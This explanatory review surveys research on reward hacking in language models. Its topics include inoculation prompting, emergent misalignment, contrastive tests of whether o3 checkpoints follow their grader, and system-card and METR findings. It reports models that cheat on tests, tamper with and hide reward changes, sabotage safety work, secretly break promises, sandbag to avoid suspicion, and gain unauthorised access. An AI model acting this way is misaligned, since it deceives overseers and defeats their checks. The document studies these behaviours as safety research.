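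A hypothetical example shows how training on honest answers could increase cheating. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts, and cheats in 60% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall cheating rate is 10.5%. After training, it cheats less in both cases, in 40% of the attempts where it reasons about the tests and 2% of the others. But it now reasons about the tests in half of its attempts, so its overall rate rises to 21%. If it had reasoned about the tests in 90% of attempts before training, its overall rate would have fallen from 54.5% to 21%.

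Results from other models fit this pattern. The same 146 answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, training without the instruction produced more cheating than training with it. These results also make it unlikely that the answers carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, although such a signal may have added to the effect in that model.

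Azarbal and colleagues also report that their model cheated nearly as much as one trained entirely on cheating answers. One commenter called this comparison misleading, because the model trained on cheating answers had trained with the instruction to cheat still in place. It may have learned to cheat when told to, so it would cheat less without the instruction. Other researchers have used this effect to limit the damage that cheating does.

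The researchers fine-tuned the model on filtered answers rather than training it with a policy gradient. A policy gradient would have made the honest answers more likely under the prompt that produced them, but this fine-tuning made them more likely under a different prompt. The filter acted like a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for cheating, with no baseline, so nothing pushed the model away from cheating. The researchers also collected all the answers before training. In an ordinary policy-gradient run, the model would have kept producing answers under the new prompt, and an accurate grader could have penalised any new cheating.

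The experiment therefore shows that training a model on honest answers can teach it more than honesty. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning with a perfect grader would produce a model that cheats. Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They tested it only on one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, and one commenter expected that doing so would make the effect mostly disappear.

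### Whether the result was expected

Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested that training a model on perfect labels might still produce unwanted behaviour. He called the result a win for his 2022 essay, which argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The training had reinforced both the right choice and the habit of considering the wrong one. He wrote that before the essay, most people had thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick.

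Oliver Daniels objected that researchers had widely discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another commenter thought the GPT-4o-mini result was different, because in the older accounts the wrong goal earns the reward, as running to the right did in CoinRun. Thinking about special-casing didn't help GPT-4o-mini write a correct program, but the model learned to do it anyway. A selection argument based only on which behaviour earns reward wouldn't predict that.

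Others thought the result followed from familiar facts about training. One pointed to prompt self-distillation, an established trick in which developers generate answers under a helpful prompt and then train the model to give them without it. That explains why a prompt can still influence a model after it is removed, but Azarbal and colleagues had removed every answer in which their prompt had its intended effect. Another commenter thought that many people would have guessed the outcome from a description of the experiment, and that Turner deserved credit mainly for thinking of an experiment worth running.

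One commenter more usefully questioned what the experiment tests. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, so training on an answer directly raises the probability of the words that came before it. Turner's 2022 claim was about computations inside the network, and he had already acknowledged in a correction that November that reward doesn't always strengthen the computations behind an action. The result is good evidence that a model learns written reasoning along with the answers, but weaker evidence for his account of what happens inside the network.

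### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat more on the kind of problem it had trained on. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether cheating in training also leads to different and worse behaviour elsewhere. They rewarded a model for increasingly serious misbehaviour across a series of tasks, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access, for the first time, to the code that calculated its reward. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide the change in seven of those. A model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

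Those rates were low, and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reports a much stronger effect in more realistic conditions. The models trained in coding environments that came from Anthropic's training of Claude and had exploitable graders. They learned about possible exploits beforehand, from documents added to their training data or from hints in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing the tests, whether or not they had solved the problem.

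Once the models had learned to cheat, they also behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the researchers asked them to work on a safety project, they tried to sabotage it in 12% of attempts. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

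We wouldn't expect any of this from the reward function alone. "Pass the tests" could naturally extend to several other goals, such as "satisfy whatever checks the work", but not to helping a malicious user. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for cheating also led to other misconduct because the two go together in the text that the models learned from before reinforcement learning.

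Ordinary safety training only partly removed the misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the cheating models further on conversations, using human-feedback methods to reward good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misconduct then disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models used tools on their own.

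Attempts to reproduce the finding with openly available models have had mixed results. In some of them, the models cheated constantly but showed almost no other misconduct. The differences could come from the models, the variety of exploits or how the models learned about those exploits, and nobody has yet established which of these factors are responsible.

### An instruction that permits cheating

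MacDiarmid and colleagues' most reliable remedy was to add a line to the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, while keeping the rewards the same. The models still learned to cheat, but when tested without the added line, they showed 75–90% less of the other misconduct than models trained without that line. Anthropic has since begun using this method when training Claude.

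The method is called inoculation prompting, and two research groups had described it a few weeks earlier for models that learn by imitating examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without the instruction, but still used capitals.

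Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect by training an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to get past them. Some runs also included an instruction such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The grader was the same with and without this instruction, and models learned to cheat either way.

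Jose and Stastny measured wider misconduct by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour, and two came from scenarios in which the tested model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the permission, but with it their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

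Nearly identical behaviour in training, under the same reward function, therefore led to quite different behaviour elsewhere. A defender of the plausible-extrapolation argument could reply that the inputs differed, since the instruction is part of what the policy observes. "Cheat when it's allowed" does extend to new situations differently from "cheat when it isn't". But the defender would then have to accept that the reward function isn't enough to predict how a model will generalise. Predicting this also requires knowing what the cheating meant in context to the model, rather than to the designers.

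The evidence for the remedy is mixed. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that an earlier replication with other open models found no measurable benefit, and their own result comes from one model and one set of problems.

### Why permission might help

One explanation, close to Turner's account, is that training strengthens both an action and the reasons behind it. When a model cheats against its developers' wishes, the reward may also strengthen its disregard for those wishes. If the developers have permitted cheating, the model can cheat while obeying them, and the reward then strengthens obedience. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that permission interrupts the association between cheating and bad character that the model learned from human text.

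A researcher on one of the two original papers began with the obedience explanation and came to doubt it. In the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, this researcher suggested that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't push it towards the character of a cheat. The researcher cited an experiment that put an instruction to cheat before honest answers. If the effect depended on agreement between instruction and answer, this should have taught the model to ignore instructions. The model did follow instructions less well after training on a dataset of Reddit posts, but not after training on code.

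The policy-gradient update shows why a smaller change to the model might be enough. Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.1 without the instruction and 0.8 with it, and training raises both probabilities to 0.99. The log-odds of cheating have to rise by 6.8 without the instruction but only 3.2 with it. Training with the instruction therefore makes less than half the change, so there is less change to generalise to other situations.

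The model may also learn to cheat only when the instruction is present. Its general character would then stay the same, because the new behaviour is tied to a cue that is missing from the tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found that arbitrary text worked less well than the instruction. But irrelevant text suppressed some of the spread in later experiments, so part of the benefit probably comes from tying the behaviour to a cue.

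In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny tested whether the model's misconduct depends on its opinion of cheating. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. They then trained it to cheat without the instruction permitting it to do so, and its misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

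This counts against the idea that a model only has to believe that cheating is acceptable, at least if its answers to questions reveal what it believes. It also fits poorly with the explanation that misconduct spreads less when training has less to change. The documents made the model start cheating sooner, yet its misconduct spread further. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misconduct, and that this outweighed any benefit from presenting cheating as acceptable. The model showed some misconduct before reinforcement learning began, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the result held when they left that scenario out.

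Documents could create a new link, however. Another 19,000 of them described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often after it learned to cheat. Learning to cheat without the documents had made no meaningful difference. The same rewards thus shifted a model's ethics in a direction that the researchers had chosen in advance. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add a link but can't override one that a model has learned from far more text, though they note that a larger or better-designed set might.

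### Where the instruction stops working

The usual tests leave out the training instruction, so they can miss behaviour that depends on it. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such behaviour by testing models with prompts that resembled the training prompts. They fine-tuned the models on examples rather than using reinforcement learning, and some of the examples were more extreme than reward hacking.

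In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model then said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as those 90 answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data nearly eliminated this in most runs. But when the test prompt included that instruction, the model said it was Hitler almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the behaviour back in some runs, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction.

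That last result is hard to explain if the model learned to behave this way because it had permission. It fits better with a model that responds to familiar words regardless of what the sentence means. But the details varied a lot between runs, and with a different training instruction, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

Other ways of suppressing misconduct also failed on some inputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. The model could have seemed safe in a test that used only ordinary questions, because it gave bad answers to them less than 0.4% of the time. When it was asked to format its answers like code, the figure rose to 25%, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

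MacDiarmid and colleagues' method differs from these experiments in two ways that probably help. Their models learned from answers they had just written, and wrote out their reasoning during training. Dubiński and colleagues tested approximations of both. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, with an instruction asking for the lies, then gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the lies, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that hadn't reasoned first, and 3.1% when the examples came from a reasoning model and included its reasoning.

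Reward hacking may be easier to inoculate against than lying or posing as Hitler, because it is less closely linked with bad character. But when MacDiarmid and colleagues added the permission to cheat to finished attempts and trained a model to imitate them, the misconduct still spread, especially in tests with tools. The benefit seems to depend on the model itself cheating under the instruction while it learns. Nobody has thoroughly tested whether models trained with full reinforcement learning misbehave again when given the instruction.

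Choosing an instruction is difficult too. In the second of the original papers, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they made the model misbehave before training, but the relationship was noisy. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, longer training weakened the effect in some cases. Specific instructions also worked better than general ones such as "obtain reward by any means possible", so developers may need to know how a model will cheat before it learns to.

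A later variant has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the plain permission with an invented token that marks a quarantined setting. Every test prompt that contained the token increased misconduct, and prompts that negated it often did too.

Some of these failures may be predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activity inside a model as it read different prompts, before it began to answer. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activity more similar to that produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. Developers could use such a measure to search for risky prompts before releasing a model, if they know which instruction to compare them with. They would have no such instruction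 if the model had learned to cheat from an unnoticed fault in a grader.

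## Measuring whether o3 checkpoints follow the grader

When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking language model and a well-behaved one act alike. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. In July 2026, they published results for four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved during its reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints shows whether a model follows its grader more as training continues. In a 2025 note, Turner had called for experiments on whether reward strengthens the thoughts about reward that models pick up from human text.

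### Changing what a model believes

The simplest method is to describe the grader in the prompt. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray-looking block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model may recognise such a conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, suspected a trap in a similar prompt and wrote its code as the user preferred.

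The team therefore trained the belief into the model. Another language model wrote thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages that treated a claim as true, such as "the grader rewards single quotes", and the model under test learned to predict their text. The later prompt doesn't mention the claim, so it can't reveal the test. The documents described only what someone wanted, because the model might have copied any AI systems they showed complying.

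Giving a model a single claim about what its grader likes was not enough to test whether it follows the grader, because the model may infer that users like the same thing and change its behaviour for their sake. The researchers saw a similar effect in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents saying that a European law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

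To prevent this, the team set the grader against another party and trained two copies of each model. One copy learns, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. A model that follows the grader will write more comprehensions in the first copy, and a model that follows users will write more in the second. If it cares about neither, or equally about both, the two copies should behave alike. The measurement is the difference between them:

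gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

R is the share of answers with feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

When averaging across features, the team used the difference in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 100% has little room to rise. For the example's rates of 90% and 60%, that difference is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.6/0.4), or about 1.8. Rates of 99% and 93% are 6 points apart but give a log-odds difference of about 2.0.

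The main experiments used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. All three are matters of taste, so a model has little reason to choose one option over the other except that someone prefers it. The parties were the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. There were about 4,600 documents for each claim about a party.

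### Models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance whom a model like o3 is trying to please, so the team first tried the method on models whose targets they had chosen. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, for instance, the gap against users was 81 points on comprehensions.

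On three other sets of coding tasks, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and when asked directly whom it served, the version trained to please users named users 82% of the time, while the other two versions named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time.

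Its behaviour fits that explanation less well. On held-out tasks like those in its training, it served its target in 72% of attempts, compared with 67% and 70% for the other two, so it had apparently learned its target about as well as they had, at least on familiar tasks. Training did move its gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, even where the gap still slightly favoured the grader. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at showing which party a single version favours overall. The o3 experiments mostly rely on comparing versions.

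### The trend over o3's training

The four o3 checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities and had not been through safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Four sets were also used with the gpt-oss-120b models, and the other ten placed a small coding job inside a moral conflict, such as pressure to falsify a compliance report. In all 14, the researchers measured only the style of the code.

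Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or European law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. The researchers put the probability of growth very close to 1 for every pair with the grader. For the other pairs, it was 0.62 for users against the leadership, 0.84 for the leadership against European law and 0.98 for users against European law.

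These probabilities account for the limited number of answers from each copy but not for random variation between fine-tuning runs, since the team trained each copy only once. The team fine-tuned a smaller model five times in one setting, and the final rates were within 4 points of each other. But those five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents might have produced more variation.

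The growth in the gap between the grader and users also depended on the task. It was clear on the short Python tasks and on one in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor. On a set of standard programming exercises, the probability that the gap had grown was only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, that probability was 0.17, so the gap had probably shrunk. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that some tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or that models may recall the invented documents less often in some settings.

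### Whether better recall explains the trend

Better recall of the documents might be the only reason a later checkpoint follows the grader more. Højmark and colleagues argue that better recall would have widened the other gaps too. But if a model gave equal weight to users and the leadership, and more weight to the grader, throughout training, better recall would widen only the gaps that include the grader, because the model would still have no preference between users and the leadership. The flat comparison pairs are therefore weaker evidence against the recall explanation than they appear.

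Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten tasks with a moral conflict, the share that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, the average gap in the grader's favour still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But this filter discarded nearly all the early checkpoint's answers on those ten tasks, and only seven or eight of the 14 sets had enough data left to include.

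When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, but the later ones seem to have considered it more often while working. Some of the increase in following the grader may therefore come from the model considering this preference more often, rather than giving it more weight when it does. Both matter for predicting what the model will do. *Physics of RL* treats how often the model considers the grader as the quantity that training on varied tasks can raise.

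Longer reasoning can't explain why the gap grew, because it grew even among answers with similar amounts of reasoning. Another less likely explanation is that the invented claims became harder to believe for some parties than for others, since graders plausibly check coding style and executives rarely issue rules about quotation marks. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but by similar amounts for every party. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's realism rating for a document may not match how strongly it absorbs the content.

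One explanation is that o3 may have thought more about code quality as it became a better programmer, and the idea of a grader may be closer to code quality than the idea of a user is. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to code, but they hadn't yet done so.

### A promise that stands in the way

The team also tested honesty, because quotation marks don't matter much. They wrote documents about agents that could finish a job only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The copies then received a coding task that required a particular editing tool, but to get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

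| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that put its developers first would have broken the promise more often in the condition where the leadership wanted the job finished. Both checkpoints broke it less often in that condition, and the difference was much larger for the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time there, despite what it had learned about the leadership's wishes. A tester who saw only that condition might have concluded that the model was honest.

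In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail it if it stopped. It made the promise, noted that using the tool would be deception, and then used the tool without telling the user.

The percentages are less reliable as estimates of how often an unmodified o3 checkpoint would break such a promise. The late checkpoint had already broken it at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate to well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since all of them discussed it. This affects the comparison between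 copies less, because both copies were given such documents.

The promise task also closely resembled the situations in the documents. The researchers tested the same copies on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. A quirk of the promise task therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern, though the honesty experiments compared only two checkpoints.

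### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. It had trained both with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. If learning to cheat makes a model more sensitive to graders, both should have larger gaps than the models they started from.

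They did on the short Python tasks. The rise from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, mentioned earlier, is in the gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties. For Kimi K2.5, the same average rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which agrees with the measurement. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the shift probably reflects something broader than the trick the models had learned. The pattern held on most of the other coding tasks, but Kimi K2.5's gaps on the promise task were small or negative and very uncertain.

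In 23 of 96 responses to questions about the documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b looked for a code repository, web page or other source that didn't exist, and never answered the question. Højmark and colleagues see this as the same search for information about the grader that it had learned in training. There was no reward to find in a plain conversation, so the behaviour looks more like a habit carried into an unfamiliar situation than a plan for earning reward.

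### When the prompt states the conflict

The team also tested o3 by stating each party's preference in the prompt. Both checkpoints again favoured the grader, but the gap didn't grow consistently from the early checkpoint to the late one. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the conflict was in the higher-priority messages that developers use to set up a model, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on one.

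Højmark and colleagues think the prompt-based results are misleading because the late checkpoint reasons more about whether it is in a test. The late checkpoint did reason more about this, but it rarely wrote that it recognised a test and then chose against the grader. Weaker instruction following may also have contributed. The late checkpoint did worse on a standard instruction-following benchmark unrelated to graders, and a model that responds less to its prompt will show smaller gaps.

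Preferring the document-based result is somewhat circular, because the researchers expected reward-seeking to grow during training and count the prompt-based method's failure to show growth against it. They also have an independent reason to distrust prompts, since models can recognise tests. Whether or not one shares their expectation, both methods show that the two checkpoints often side with the grader, but they show different trends.

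A small change to the prompt can reverse the results of the prompt-based method, as happened with GPT-5.5. When the conflict was in the user's message, the model's gaps were 19 points in the grader's favour against the leadership and 40 points against users. After the researchers added a short line hinting at a hidden purpose, the gaps became 9 and 5 points against the grader.

The document-based method may not last either. In the comments on Højmark and colleagues' forum post, a reader asked whether it worked only because developers hadn't yet trained models to distrust such documents. One of the researchers replied that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would know more about the world and notice false claims more easily. The researcher added that even current models could probably learn to spot them. The team had scanned about 80,000 answers for such suspicions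 and found one in which a model wondered whether its information about the grader was a red herring, but a model could have doubts that it didn't write down.

### What the gap doesn't reveal

The gap can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval as an end or only as a means, such as to avoid retraining. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* expresses doubt that the o3 version studied there was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. But the paper calls it surprising that a model of that ability could arrive at strategies and motives for gaming its training before alignment training began.

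The experiments also changed what models believed the grader wanted, but did not try to convince them that there was no grader. They therefore support predictions about what a model does when it thinks something is scoring it, but provide much less evidence about what it would do otherwise. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, which are very different from months of independent research.

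Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page presents the finding as "production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking". The evidence for a trend comes from one run of one model family, before the safety training a released model would receive. A commenter on the forum post expected safety training to make models favour the leadership more, but pointed out that it evidently hadn't removed the lean towards the grader in gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5.5. The researchers had no earlier checkpoints of those two models, so they couldn't measure how much safety training had helped.

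### Reasoning about graders in frontier models

The contrastive measurement followed an earlier study of what models write in their reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative ...". For example, a model working through a story about a company's accounts might start reasoning about how its answer will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming increased during capabilities-focused training of o3 and newer models, across alignment tests, capability tests and games.

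Metagaming is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward-seeking. A model might think about its grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader without writing about it. One critic, in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, read the published transcripts and doubted that they showed what Schoen and Nitishinskaya said they did. Someone replying on their behalf pointed out that they had described metagaming as generally useful reasoning that is harmless in itself, and that successful reward hacking had stayed very rare in the training environments over the period they studied. The increase in metagaming is therefore poor evidence that o3 was cheating more, though a model that reasons about its grader is better placed to cheat if it finds an opportunity.

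Small details can determine whether a model reasons this way. A commenter on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* described a test environment with about 100 variants, of which only one, a request for a realistic phishing email, led the model to think at length about grading. The commenter also reported that the model often justified a misaligned action by interpreting the situation so that its developers would have wanted the action, and wondered whether this might explain why o3 hadn't developed the broad misconduct that reward hacking sometimes causes. Inoculation prompting works similarly, except that the developers give the model permission.

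### Evidence from Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in its own models and reports the results in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing. Højmark and colleagues cite several of these cards. Early in training, snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 produced guesses about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

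According to passages from the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a commenter quoted under Højmark and colleagues' forum post, unspoken awareness of a grader was common in coding environments with exploitable graders. It mostly seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to be acting to satisfy the grader it imagined. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model earned less reward and showed less of three behaviours that graders seemed to encourage.

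Those behaviours were mainly habits of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies when it suppressed the awareness, so the model's good behaviour doesn't seem to have depended on thinking about a grader, at least in those tests. This result contrasts sharply with the late o3 checkpoint's promises, but the two studies used different models, training and methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast.

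The same card reports that these internal signs were weaker in deployment than in training. This may partly explain why the model behaved differently in the two settings, but something other than awareness of a grader must also have influenced some of its coding habits, because making the training environments more like deployment changed those habits considerably while reducing grader awareness only modestly.

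An episode in the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to classify. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only maximised its score would have submitted the correct answers. Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include anyone monitoring a model, so they can still count this as reward-seeking. But a broader definition is less useful for predicting whether a model will try to raise its score or pass a human check when the two conflict.

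### What OpenAI's agents wanted to know

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. On METR's standard set-up, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* reported that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That fits reward-seeking, but agents unsure what their task required might also want to know how it would be scored. To separate these motives, researchers would need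 to test whether agents with different beliefs about the scorer act differently.
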